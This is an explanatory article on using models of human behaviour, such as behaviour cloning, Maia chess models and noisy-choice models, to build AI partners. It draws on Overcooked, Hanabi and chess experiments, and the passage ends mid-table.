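# Modelling human behaviour to build AI that collaborates well with people

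## The claim and how it can be tested

In human-AI collaboration, a person and an AI system share a task, and the outcome depends on what both do. For example, a program may cook alongside a player in a video game, a self-driving car may merge between human drivers, or a diagnostic system may give advice that a doctor is free to ignore. One proposal for building such systems starts with a *human model*, a program that predicts what a person will do in a given situation. The AI then uses those predictions to choose its own actions.

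*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) describes Maia, a chess network trained on games between people to output the move a player of a given strength would probably make, instead of the move most likely to win. The paper also states the proposal clearly, concluding that there is "substantial promise" in designing AI for collaboration by "first accurately modeling granular human decision-making", meaning decision by decision. This detail matters because a person and a program can be right equally often but in different cases, so matching a person's overall strength does little to predict what they will do next. For example, weakening a strong chess engine until amateurs can beat it does not make it choose amateurs' moves. However, the paper tested only Maia's predictions, without anyone having it as a partner, so it remained a conjecture that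 good prediction would lead to good collaboration.

### Necessary, helpful or sufficient

"Promise" is loose enough to cover three different claims, and the same experiment can support one of them while refuting another.

The strongest claim is that a human model is *necessary*. Rohin Shah and Micah Carroll came close to saying this in the title of a blog post, "Collaborating with Humans Requires Understanding Them", which the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley announced (CHAI, 2019). An AI built without any records of human behaviour would disprove the claim if it worked as well with people as the best AI built with such records. But an AI that adjusts to its partner during play also learns something about that partner, so the claim is meaningful only if "human model" means something learned from human behaviour before the AI and its partner meet.

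The claim that a human model is *sufficient* is nearly a truism if the model is perfect. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) wrote in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that if we could accurately predict how people act in any given situation, coordinating with them would reduce to learning a best response. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as "at an amber light, brake nine times in ten". A *best response* is the policy that scores highest with one given partner. For example, if the oncoming driver always swerves to her right, the best response is to swerve to your own right. By definition, no policy scores higher with the actual person than the best response to that person. But to find it, the model must be accurate even in situations that arise only because the AI does something no human partner would do, and it must account for whatever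 the person has learned about the AI after ten rounds together. Real models are imperfect in these cases, so the open question is whether a fairly accurate model yields a fairly good partner.

The remaining version, that a human model is *helpful*, is a matter of degree. Carroll, Shah and colleagues hypothesised in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) that bringing human data or models into training would significantly improve an AI's teamwork with people. Testing this requires a comparison with AI trained without them, and the result may depend on the task, the amount of human data and what the AI would otherwise have assumed about its partner.

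### Why competition is more forgiving

One objection is that an AI may not need to study people to help them, since programs can beat people without studying them. AlphaZero reached superhuman chess without seeing a human game. It learned by *self-play*, in which an agent trains by playing with copies of itself.

Carroll and colleagues answered with two small game trees. In each, the AI moves left or right and then the person does the same. In the first game, which is competitive, the AI's gain is the person's loss. The AI assumes that the person will choose the reply that is worst for it, so it goes right, expecting 3. The person picks the other branch by mistake, and the AI gets 7. In the second game, both players receive the same reward. The AI assumes that the person will choose the reply that is best for both, so it goes left, expecting 8. The person makes a mistake again, and the pair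 gets 1, the lowest payoff in the tree. An AI that had foreseen this mistake would have gone right and could not have done worse.

The asymmetry is general. Let V(a, h) be the score when the AI plays policy a and the person plays policy h, and let a₀ and h₀ be the pair of policies that ideal play would produce. In a two-player game of pure competition, V(a₀, h) ≥ V(a₀, h₀) for every h, so the AI gets at least the score it planned for, whatever the person does. In a game with shared reward, a₀ and h₀ are the pair with the highest joint score, so V(a₀, h) ≤ V(a₀, h₀) for every h. A partner who departs from h₀ can then only lower the score or leave it unchanged, and nothing limits how far it can fall.

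Even without human mistakes, collaboration can fail because a shared-reward game often has several equally good solutions. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Hanabi Challenge* that equilibria in two-player competitive games are interchangeable, so each player can play their part of a different equilibrium and lose nothing. This is not guaranteed in cooperative games. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road do fine if both keep left or both keep right, but badly if each follows a different rule. Keeping left is a *convention*, a shared but arbitrary way of doing something.

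Self-play produces conventions by accident. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that must avoid each other. In self-play they learn to swerve either left or right, and the side varies randomly between training runs. Each robot always avoids its own copy, but the robots crash half the time in *cross-play*, which pairs agents that were not trained together to see whether they coordinate.

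Hu and colleagues offer a still smaller case, which also lends some support to the rival view. Two strangers each pick one of ten levers. If they pick the same one, both score 1 point for any of nine levers, or 0.9 for the tenth. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and scores a full point with its copy. Two agents from separate training runs rarely match, and picking at random among the nine earns about 0.11 points on average. Reasoning about the game does better. Because the nine levers are indistinguishable, two careful strangers should both pick the tenth and score 0.9, and they can work this out without any record of anyone's behaviour. This is *zero-shot coordination*, working well with a new partner without practising together. However, people also draw on shared knowledge that isn't in the rules, such as what they know about New York when asked where to meet a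 lost friend there. An agent that reasons from the rules alone has no access to that knowledge.

### Overcooked and Hanabi

Most of the experiments use one of two games. Carroll and colleagues built theirs on the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small grid kitchen, and at each time step each cook moves up, down, left or right, stays put, or "interacts" with whatever they are facing. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns the team 20 points, and the score is usually the total after a fixed time, which was 400 steps in the original experiments.

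The difficulty comes from the floor plans. In Cramped Room the cooks bump into each other. In Coordination Ring they have to agree on a direction of travel, and in Forced Coordination neither can make a soup alone. In Asymmetric Advantages each cook is closer to a different part of the work, and in Counter Circuit it is better to pass onions across a counter than to carry them around it. Suppose a person stands beside a finished soup and a stack of dishes, and the AI faces a pot that still needs an onion. In the quickest plan, the person adds the onion and the AI delivers the soup, but most people would grab a dish. An AI that expects the person to follow the quickest plan also goes for a dish, so neither fills the pot.

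*OvercookedV2* (2025) found that the original Overcooked game is not a meaningful test of zero-shot coordination, and proposed harder kitchens. The finding casts some doubt on methods tested only in the original game. Researchers still use its kitchens, however. For example, in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people played in Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring.

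*Hanabi* is a card game for two to five players who win or lose together. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour from 1 up to 5. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On a turn, a player may play a card, discard one, or use one of eight shared tokens to give a teammate a hint. A hint names a colour or a number and points out all the matching cards in that teammate's hand. Discarding recovers a token. The team loses a life when someone plays a card that fits no stack. The team scores one point per card on the stacks, up to 25, but under the published rules it scores zero if it loses a third life.

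There are too few tokens to describe every card fully, so good players read intentions. If a teammate spends a scarce token to tell you that one of your cards is red, they probably want you to play it. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measured how much this matters in 425 online games, nearly all between two people. For every card played, it computed the exact chance of failure from the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. People's plays failed 26.2 percentage points less often than this calculation predicted. On the same turns, the card that looked safest from the literal information would have failed 15.6% of the time, against 5.3% for the card people chose. These players belong to a community that teaches a written system of conventions, so casual players probably rely on conventions less. Still, a partner who takes hints literally would miss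 much of what players like these mean.

### From a better model to a better result

Every version of the claim assumes that a better model of human behaviour changes what the AI does, and that this change improves the joint result. Either assumption can fail. The best response to a crude model may also be the best response to an accurate one, in which case the extra accuracy makes no difference. Or the AI may act differently and the person may compensate, leaving the score unchanged.

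The most common way to get a human model is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a network on records of human play to output the action the human took. For example, a network shown thousands of moments when Overcooked players held an onion near a half-full pot learns how often they dropped it in. Carroll and colleagues trained one AI with such a clone as its partner and others in self-play or within a population of agents, and in most kitchens the clone-trained AI did better with real people. The clone also predicted what people did in those games decently, while the self-play agents predicted it poorly. These results fit the chain, but they don't show that the clone's resemblance to people caused the improvement. A clone acts more randomly than a self-play partner, so an AI trained with one meets a wider range of situations and may become more robust for that reason, even if the clone doesn't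 resemble real people. Carroll and colleagues raised this alternative and thought it unlikely, partly because population training should also produce more robust agents but did not solve the problem of working with people. They did not rule it out.

A clean test would hold the AI's learning method fixed and vary only the quality of the human model. One AI might train with a clone built from fifty human games, another with a clone built from fifty thousand, and a third with a partner as erratic as the clones but unlike any person. The experimenters would check how well each model predicts people who are playing with the AI, since records of people playing with each other leave out the situations the AI creates. They would also check that the AIs act differently, then score each one with people it has never met, using several training runs per method so that one lucky run doesn't determine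 the result. The people should also say how the partnership felt, because a capable player can score well with a bad partner by doing all the work.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) came fairly close to this in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*. They used the same learning algorithm and the same kind of human records to train one AI with a plain clone and another with a richer model meant to capture differences between players. In games with 80 people, the richer model raised the score in one of two kitchens.

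### Why a human proxy is weaker evidence

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often test an AI with a *human proxy*, a model of human behaviour that stands in for a person as the AI's partner. Carroll and colleagues, for example, split their human games into two halves, then trained the AI with a clone built from one half and tested it with a clone built from the other. The clone-trained AI had a larger advantage in that test than with real people. They guessed that people, unlike a fixed clone, work out an awkward partner's habits and adapt.

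The two clones in such a test are also built the same way, so they probably have the same faults. An AI that has learned to exploit one clone's faults will seem to play well with the other. Because of this problem, Liang and colleagues left the clone-trained AIs out of their proxy tests and treated play with people as the gold standard.

Testing an AI with simulated people can make the results hard to interpret, as in the card game Hanabi. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built proxies for human players from more than 100,000 human games. With these proxies, an AI trained as the best response to a clone of a small public set of games averaged 19.41 points. The same method with a clone of the entire collection averaged 22.59, which suggests that better data for the human model produces a better partner. But the proxies were developed from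 clones of that same collection, so the second AI had in effect practised with a partner much like the ones used to test it. An agent trained with no human games scored 21.04, above the first AI and below the second. If the proxies play as people do, that result counts against the view that human records are necessary, but it is hard to confirm that they do without testing with people.

There is some direct evidence of what clones lose. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) trained a clone on 1,700 human Hanabi games and had it play with a software partner. The clone kept the common habit of playing a new card as soon as a colour hint touches it, but lost a rarer convention in which a colour hint to one card means that the player should play another. On such plays, people fail 61.3 percentage points less often than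 the literal information predicts, while the clone failed 5.7 points more often, though with wide uncertainty. An AI that handled this convention badly could pass a test with such a clone and then fail with the people the clone copies. Fukushima and Puphal did not measure the proxies of Dizdarević and colleagues, which had far more data and further training. Clones of a software player improved with more games, so those proxies may have kept more.

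Language models that play customers raise the same worry. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested one customer-service agent on the same 165 tasks with 451 people and with 31 simulated users. They found that the simulated users were too cooperative, which inflated the agent's success rate. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) also compared simulated users with people, and found that the simulations made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, so subtracting a constant bias would not correct the results.

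Proxies are still useful because they can play a thousand games with every candidate under identical conditions, which no group of volunteers will do. They are also good at exposing an AI that can cooperate only with copies of itself. Some studies now report scores with both proxies and people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) did so in Overcooked, with 40 human participants. Dizdarević and colleagues write that the ultimate validation of their proxies requires direct play with humans.

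## How models learn to predict human decisions

Chess has become the main test case for models of human decisions. Lichess, a free online platform, publishes its games with every move, the players' ratings and the time left on each clock, so a model can learn from millions of decisions whose context is known. The ratings measure skill, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of the time. The average rating was about 1525 when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia in 2020.

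### Maia

Maia predicts human chess moves with nine neural networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in its band. Maia adapts AlphaZero's design but trains on human games instead of self-play. Each network takes in the current position and each player's previous six moves, and outputs a probability for every legal move.

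Behaviour cloning trains the network to predict the moves people made. After each batch of examples, the algorithm adjusts the network to give those moves higher probability. It does this by reducing the *cross-entropy*, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the move the person chose. The value of −log p is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero.

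AlphaZero also uses tree search, which means playing out possible continuations and comparing where they lead. Maia skips this step and picks the move with the highest probability. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that adding even a small search made Maia's predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate, though later methods search without that loss. Including the previous moves in Maia's input made its predictions about 3 points more accurate.

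The test used 10,000 games from each rating band, all from a month kept out of training. It excluded the first ten half-moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. That left about 500,000 positions per band. *Prediction accuracy* is the share of human actions that match a model's first guess.

Every Maia network's accuracy was between 46% and 53% in every rating band. The network trained on 1100-rated players did best on players rated just above that, at 50.8%, and the one trained on 1900-rated players did best on its own band, at 52.9%. Each network was generally most accurate near the band it was trained on and less accurate on bands above and below. This pattern means that the networks learned what distinguishes players of one level from players of another.

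### Why a weakened engine does not play like a person

Chess sites had long offered beatable opponents by limiting how far ahead an engine searches. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 such versions of Stockfish, the strongest traditional engine of the time, and found that they matched only 33–41% of human moves. The versions that searched further ahead generally predicted best, even for weak players they would easily beat. All the versions matched strong players more often than weak ones, so limiting the search had not made the engine play like a weak player.

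Another way to weaken Leela, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero, is to use a copy from early in its training. The best copy matched 46% of human moves. One mid-strength copy matched about 40% whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

The likely reason is that engines and people are weak in different ways. An engine limited to five half-moves checks the lines within that limit and little beyond it. A beginner may miss an immediate attack on the queen, yet follow a familiar plan for ten moves. Human players of different strengths, however, have a lot in common. Any two of the five Maia networks that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg compared chose the same move in at least 65% of positions, more often than any of them matched any engine.

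### Predicting mistakes

Predicting whether a person will make a bad move may be more useful to an assistant than predicting the exact move. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network for this. They used Stockfish to evaluate positions and counted a move as a blunder if it cut the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. The training data contained 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves. The test set had equal numbers of each, so random guessing would score 50%.

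The network scored 67.7% from the board alone and 71.7% when it also had information such as the players' ratings, the time remaining and the engine's evaluation. A random forest, a simpler method, scored 63.0% with the same information. Most moves in ordinary play are not blunders, so an assistant that relied on this network would raise more false alarms than the balanced test suggests.

Groups were easier to predict than individuals. For positions that had come up more than ten times, another network predicted whether more than 10% of the players had blundered there, and was right 76.9% of the time. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg suggest that grouping decisions removes some of the noise.

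### One model for all levels, and what came after

Because the nine Maia networks learned separately, their predictions for neighbouring rating bands can be inconsistent. For example, they may predict that 1300-rated players will find the right move, 1400-rated players will miss it and 1500-rated players will find it. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. Its accuracy at predicting human moves, averaged over three skill groups, was 53.3%, compared with 51.4% for the best of the nine earlier networks.

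The gain in consistency was larger. The predicted probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating, as one would expect, in 27% of positions for Maia-2, compared with 1% for the original. Maia-2 also allows one player's rating to be changed while everything else stays the same. Changing the rating of the player to move altered the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating altered it in at most 6%.

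Different papers usually measure accuracy on different test positions. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compares models on the same 884,049 positions from fast games between people. The paper's own model is Maia-3.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (network nearest the player's rating) | 2020 | 92 million across the nine networks | 51.6% |
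| Maia-2 | 2024 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Allie, without search | 2024 | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Maia-3 | 2026 | 79 million | 57.1% |

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduces Allie, a chess model that treats a game like a text in which each move is a word. It predicts the next move from all the moves so far, as well as how long the player will think and whether they will resign. Allie resigned in 86.4% of the positions where people did, and in only 0.1% of those where they did not.

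Maia-3 went back to representing the board, with each of the 64 squares as a separate unit, and a small version with 5 million parameters nearly equalled Allie. The table's comparison slightly disadvantages Maia-2, which learned from slower games than those in the test. But when *Matilda* (2026) compared Maia-2 and Maia-3 on slower games, unlike those Maia-3 had learned from, Maia-3 was still more accurate, by 55.1% to 51.3% for players rated 1500–1800. Its accuracy was 52.1% for players rated 900–1200 and 61.2% for those rated 2500–2800, so strong players seem easier to predict.

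Much of the recent progress comes from giving models more context. Later results suggest that a game's history matters more than Tang and colleagues thought when they left earlier moves out of Maia-2. They had reasoned that the current position contains everything needed to choose a move and that history has little effect on people. Monroe and colleagues found that adding the previous seven positions raised accuracy substantially, and that adding more positions brought no significant improvement. A player who has spent three moves preparing an attack will probably continue it, and the current position may not reveal the plan. In *Otter* (2026), a model given only the position reached 47.6% accuracy, while the full model, which also uses time and history, reached 55.2% on that paper's own test.

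Time pressure can also help a model predict moves. The Maia training data excludes moves made with less than 30 seconds left on the player's clock, so the models never learn how people play in a hurry. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained two otherwise nearly identical networks, one with the clock as an input and one without. Including the clock improved move prediction by only 0.7 points overall, but by 2.5 points when players had less than 5% of their starting time left.

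The effect on mistakes was clearer. In a sample of these desperate positions, people blundered on 11.6% of moves, compared with 11.4% for the network with a clock and 9.5% for the one without. Dziwniel and Lu then gave the network with a clock the same boards but false inputs that showed plenty of time, and its blunder rate fell to 9.0%, so it was responding to the clock itself and not just to the kinds of position that arise late in a game.

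A larger version of the model has the highest accuracy so far under Maia-3's test rules, at 57.9% against Maia-3's 57.5%. The lead grew to 1.3 points when the test also included very fast games and time scrambles, which were not in Maia-3's training data.

### Individual players

Two chess players with the same rating can play very differently. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) made a personal model for each of 400 players by further training a Maia network on that player's games. On average, the personal models predicted a player's moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the best Maia network for that player.

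A personal model needed thousands of a player's games to predict their moves better than the nearest Maia. With 40,000 games, its accuracy was 58.0%, compared with Maia's 52.8%. With 5,000 games, its advantage was under 2 percentage points, and with 1,000 it was 3 points worse than Maia, probably because it had memorised those games. Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played 5,000 games, which would take about 1,000 hours of play.

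In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) cut the number of games needed to about 20. They first trained Maia-2 further on a varied set of people who had played many games, so that it learned how individuals tend to differ. For a newcomer, a second network finds the most similar people in that set, and the newcomer's model starts from a blend of their profiles. After 20 games, the model predicted 53.2% of the newcomer's moves, compared with 51.5% for ordinary Maia-2. With 500 games it reached 53.7%, so most of the benefit came early. This is encouraging for collaboration, since an assistant will rarely have thousands of examples of its user's behaviour.

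Personal models can also be used to identify people. McIlroy-Young and colleagues took 100 games by an unknown player and checked which of the 400 models best predicted the player's moves. This identified the right player 98% of the time. Using only the player's blunders worked slightly better than using all the moves, so people's mistakes seem especially distinctive. The researchers warn that the method could expose people who want to remain anonymous.

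### Models with built-in assumptions

The networks described so far start with almost no theory of how people choose, so they need millions of examples. The alternative is to build some theory into the model.

*A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that encodes textbook opening advice, such as controlling the centre, bringing out pieces quickly and castling early. The program tracks how far a player has followed each piece of advice, and a simple classifier uses this record to judge candidate moves. The classifier learned from only 5,000 games and was right 80–84% of the time, compared with 47–53% for the Maia networks in the same results table.

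These figures measure different things. The classifier decides whether the person played a given move, and its data has equal numbers of played and unplayed moves, so random guessing would be right about half the time. Maia must pick one move out of twenty or more. When Skidanov and colleagues tried to estimate how likely each move was, which is closer to Maia's task, they could not match Maia. They also covered only openings by players rated 1200 to 1600. Their method does have the advantage that one can see which principles led to a prediction.

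A more general theory is that people choose noisily, but make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. This is the noisy-choice model, also known as Boltzmann rationality. If Q(s, a) is the value to the person of taking action a in situation s, the probability of that action is

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. As *Human irrationality* (2021) explains, β = 0 gives completely random choices, and the choices approach perfection as β grows. Suppose that fetching a dish is worth 2 to a cook and fetching an onion is worth 1. With β = 1, the cook fetches the dish 73% of the time, and with β = 3, 95% of the time.

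The formula also has a mathematical argument behind it. If we know only that a person's choices achieve a certain reward on average, many probability distributions could describe those choices. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) shows that the noisy-choice formula gives the one with the highest entropy, which means that using it adds no other assumptions about how the person chooses.

The model is attractive when data are scarce, because β is the only number to fit once the values are known. But it always gives actions of equal value equal probability, so it cannot represent a person who often makes one mistake and never makes another that is equally bad. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more broadly that noise does not cover all the ways in which people fall short of the best choice. Some errors are systematic, and *Human irrationality* represents several of these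 by changing other parts of the calculation, for instance by giving future rewards less weight for a short-sighted person or raising the odds of good outcomes for an optimist.

In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023), Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, at MIT and the University of Washington, attribute people's suboptimal choices to limited thinking instead of random noise. They run a problem-solving algorithm that improves its answer step by step, and record what it would choose at each step. They then compare this record with a person's actual choices to estimate where the person stopped thinking. The model uses this stopping point, called the *inference budget*, to predict the person's choices in similar problems.

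"Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets" presents a model that predicts people's decisions by estimating their budgets, meaning how much computation they do before choosing. The paper tests it on three tasks: working out where people were heading from their routes, what speakers meant from their words, and what chess players would do next. On all three, it matched or beat the noisy-choice model, which treats people's mistakes as random deviations from the best choice. The estimated budgets were also meaningful, since they correlated with players' skill and with the difficulty of the task.

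A thinking budget is useful only if the algorithm it cuts short considers options in roughly the way people do. This would explain why Stockfish with a limited search predicted people badly at all 15 depths. Because no depth predicted well, choosing the right one for each player would probably not have helped much.

### A general model of human choice

All these chess models are confined to one game. Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, is meant to predict choices in any psychology experiment that can be put into words. They fine-tuned a Llama language model on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. It predicted the choices of people who were not in the training data better than existing cognitive models did, and it also worked on new tasks.

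Critics accept that Centaur predicts well, but doubt that it can stand in for a person. When it predicts someone's next choice, it uses that person's real earlier choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), by Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, examined the behaviour Centaur generates by itself and found that it diverged systematically from that of people. This matters for collaboration because a human model that serves as an AI's training partner must also generate behaviour, without real choices to correct it when it drifts.

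### What limits accuracy

After six years of work, the best models for predicting human chess moves still get more than four in ten wrong. Some of these errors are unavoidable. Suppose that in one position, 60% of players recapture with a pawn and 40% with a knight. The best single guess is right 60% of the time. If the same people always choose the knight, a model given the player's identity could predict every case correctly. But if each person chooses the knight four times in ten, the player's identity won't improve the prediction.

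The success of personal models shows that people differ from one another in lasting ways. Tang and colleagues add that even the same player won't always make the same decision in the same position, which puts the ceiling on prediction accuracy "far below 100%". Nobody knows the exact ceiling. Adding history and the clock improved predictions, which suggests that some of what looked like randomness came from information the models lacked, so the ceiling may be higher than it seemed in 2020.

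Accuracy also doesn't measure how well a model predicts the frequency of each choice, which matters when the model is used to train an AI partner. Suppose that, for the same recapture, one model gives the pawn 60% and the knight 40%, while another gives them 99% and 1%. Both guess the pawn, so both are 60% accurate, but their cross-entropies are 0.67 and 1.85, using natural logarithms. An AI that trained with the second model would rarely encounter the knight recapture, though people choose it 40% of the time. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) also criticises accuracy as a measure of playing style. Training Maia-2 further on individual players raised its mean accuracy by only 0.5%.

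### From predicting moves to playing with people

Most of these results come from records of finished games. When the models have played with people, they have usually been opponents. Four versions of Allie and the original Maia played a total of 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. One version of Allie, which used no search, had predicted human moves better than Maia, and it sampled its moves from those predictions, adjusted to the opponent's rating. Yet it scored only 11% against players rated above 2400, when an equal opponent would score 50%. Zhang and colleagues report that it lost pieces in ways that strong players do not. One such mistake can lose a game that was otherwise played well, but it has little effect on a model's score in a test that grades each move separately.

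Maia-2 also played people on Lichess in a randomised experiment, where 41.2% of its opponents asked for a rematch, against 40.3% for the original Maia. This suggests that the more accurate model was at least as pleasant to play against. Dziwniel and Lu have not yet tested their model with people, and they note that matching human moves and timing more closely may not make it seem more human.

A model of human behaviour would also be subject to *distribution shift* in collaboration, because an AI teammate creates situations that were rare or absent in the training data. Some chess agents have since played as partners of Maia, but Maia does not adapt to a teammate the way a person might.

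Athul Paul Jacob, lead author on the inference-budget paper, hopes that such models will lead to better assistants. In MIT EECS's *To build a better AI helper, start by modeling the irrational behavior*, he suggests that an AI that foresees a mistake "could step in and offer a better way to do it". The three tasks in his paper tested how well the models forecast behaviour, but did not test this kind of intervention.

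## Training an AI with an imitation of a human partner

The most direct way to use a human model in collaboration is to let an AI practise with it. Carroll and colleagues did this in Overcooked in 2019 to find out whether even a crude model of people would be better than none. Their model was crude compared with chess models, which learn from millions of games, because they had only about 16 games per kitchen.

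### From recorded games to a trained AI

Carroll and colleagues recruited pairs of players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each game lasted about 1,200 time steps. The researchers dropped games that ended early or in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could score alone. This left between 12 games (Forced Coordination) and 17 (Asymmetric Advantages) per kitchen.

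The researchers randomly split each kitchen's games into two halves and trained a clone on each, one as the AI's training partner and the other as the human proxy. Because there was so little data, each clone received 64 hand-picked facts, such as the position of the nearest onion relative to the player, rather than a full description of the kitchen. It then gave a probability for each of the six possible actions. The clones sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so a fixed rule made them act at random after three steps in the same place.

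The next step turns a two-player game into a one-player game. What happens in a kitchen depends on both cooks, but if one of them is a clone, the AI can treat it as part of the kitchen, like a pot that takes 20 steps to cook. Let T(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that situation s leads to situation s′ when the AI takes action a and its partner takes action b. Let h(b | s) be the probability that the clone takes action b. For the AI, the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a is then

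Σ h(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b),

where the sum runs over the partner's possible actions b. The AI can now look for its best response to the clone by ordinary reinforcement learning, which means trying out actions and gradually favouring those that lead to more reward.

In most kitchens, an AI that trained with a competent clone from the start tended to let the clone earn all the points and never learned to play well itself. Carroll and colleagues therefore began with self-play, in which the AI trains with a copy of itself, and gradually replaced the copy with the clone. They skipped the self-play stage in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can score alone. Dizdarević and colleagues later used the same sequence in Hanabi.

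The clone-trained AI was compared with two others that used no human records. One trained in self-play. The other belonged to a population of three agents that trained with one another, while the algorithm periodically replaced the weakest agent with a copy of the strongest and slightly changed the copy's training settings.

### Results with the proxy and with people

In the first experiment, each AI played 400-step games with the human proxy. The self-play and population agents scored far lower than when paired with themselves, and struggled even to match the score of a clone playing in the AI's place. The clone-trained AI scored much higher, closer to that of an agent that had trained with the proxy itself.

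Those last two agents learned in the same way and differed mainly in how accurate their human model was. The agent with a perfect model of its test partner scored higher than the one with an approximation, at least when the partner was software.

In the second experiment, 60 people each played all five kitchens with one of the three AIs. The type of AI significantly affected the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01), and the clone-trained AI scored higher than both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population agent (p < .01). In some kitchens, a person paired with the clone-trained AI also outscored pairs of people. Using the clone itself as the partner would probably not have produced such high scores, since an imitation rarely performs better than the people it copies.

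However, the advantage was clear in only three of the five kitchens. In the other two, the AI trained with the clone did about as well as the better of the alternatives.

The overall result also depends partly on which games count. Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games after looking through them, mainly because people were watching the AI or getting in its way instead of cooking. With these games included, the clone-trained AI still beat the population agent, but its lead over the self-play agent fell just short of significance (p = .06). The exclusions were spread fairly evenly over the three AIs, so they probably didn't create the effect. But some people would also test the limits of an AI in real use.

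The recorded games suggest how practice with a clone helped. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots, and would wait for the person to deliver a soup from it while the person was filling the other. The clone-trained AI used both pots. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population agents usually stuck to one direction and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way. The clone-trained AI also stuck to the shorter path when taking a dish to a finished soup, but it tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions.

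### Where the human model failed

Carroll and colleagues attribute the weak results in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit to the clone. When paired with themselves, most clones scored about as well as an average person in the other three kitchens, but much worse in these two. The AI had therefore been trained with a partner that did not play like a person.

Training with a good clone did not always produce an AI that collaborated well. In one of the two positions in Asymmetric Advantages, reinforcement learning worked poorly, and the AI left most of the hard work to its partner.

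An experiment with planners shows how bad the results can be when the human model is slightly wrong. A planner searches through possible sequences of actions during the game and picks the best, instead of learning habits in training. The search took so much computation that Carroll and colleagues could try it in only two kitchens, and they tested it only with the proxy.

One planner replanned after every step on the assumption that both cooks would follow the best joint plan. It scored very well with a copy of itself but far worse with the proxy, apparently because its plans were based on a partner that moved much faster. A planner with an exact model of the proxy performed well, but one that used the training clone to predict the proxy often scored little or nothing, because it and the proxy got stuck in loops.

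To keep the search manageable, the researchers made the clone and the proxy always take their most probable action. Suppose the planner waits because it predicts that the proxy will step aside, but the proxy waits too. Nothing in the kitchen has changed, so the planner makes the same prediction again, and both keep waiting until the game ends. A little randomness would break many such loops, so the experiment probably exaggerates the danger. Still, it shows that an AI can collaborate poorly even when its human model is fairly accurate.

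### Did the clone help because it resembled people?

Carroll and colleagues concluded that the AI benefited from a more realistic model of its partner. Another possible explanation is that the clone's varied behaviour helped. In that case, a source of variety that is easier to collect than human games might work as well. The researchers gave two reasons for doubting this explanation.

Their first reason, that population training did not solve the problem, is weak evidence about what a more varied set of partners could do. The population that failed had only three agents, and agents that train together can develop shared habits much as one agent does with its copy. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) themselves note in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* that such populations tend to settle on overly specific solutions in collaborative games.

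The second reason was that a planner can plan from any situation, so unfamiliar ones should not be a problem, yet it still did badly when its model of its partner was wrong. This is the better argument, since it separates knowledge of the partner from experience of many situations. But knowing the partner helped the planner only when the knowledge was exact, and nobody has an exact model of a real person. The benefit disappeared with the clone, which is the realistic case.

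Later experiments have made the alternative more plausible. *OvercookedV2* tested it with ten ordinary self-play agents and ten that began their practice games in situations taken from games between different agents. The second group still trained only with copies of themselves, so they learned nothing about how other partners behave. The table gives their average scores in the three kitchens where ordinary self-play agents had trouble with new partners.

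| Kitchen | Ordinary training: with own copy | Ordinary training: with other agents | Varied starts: with own copy | Varied starts: with other agents |
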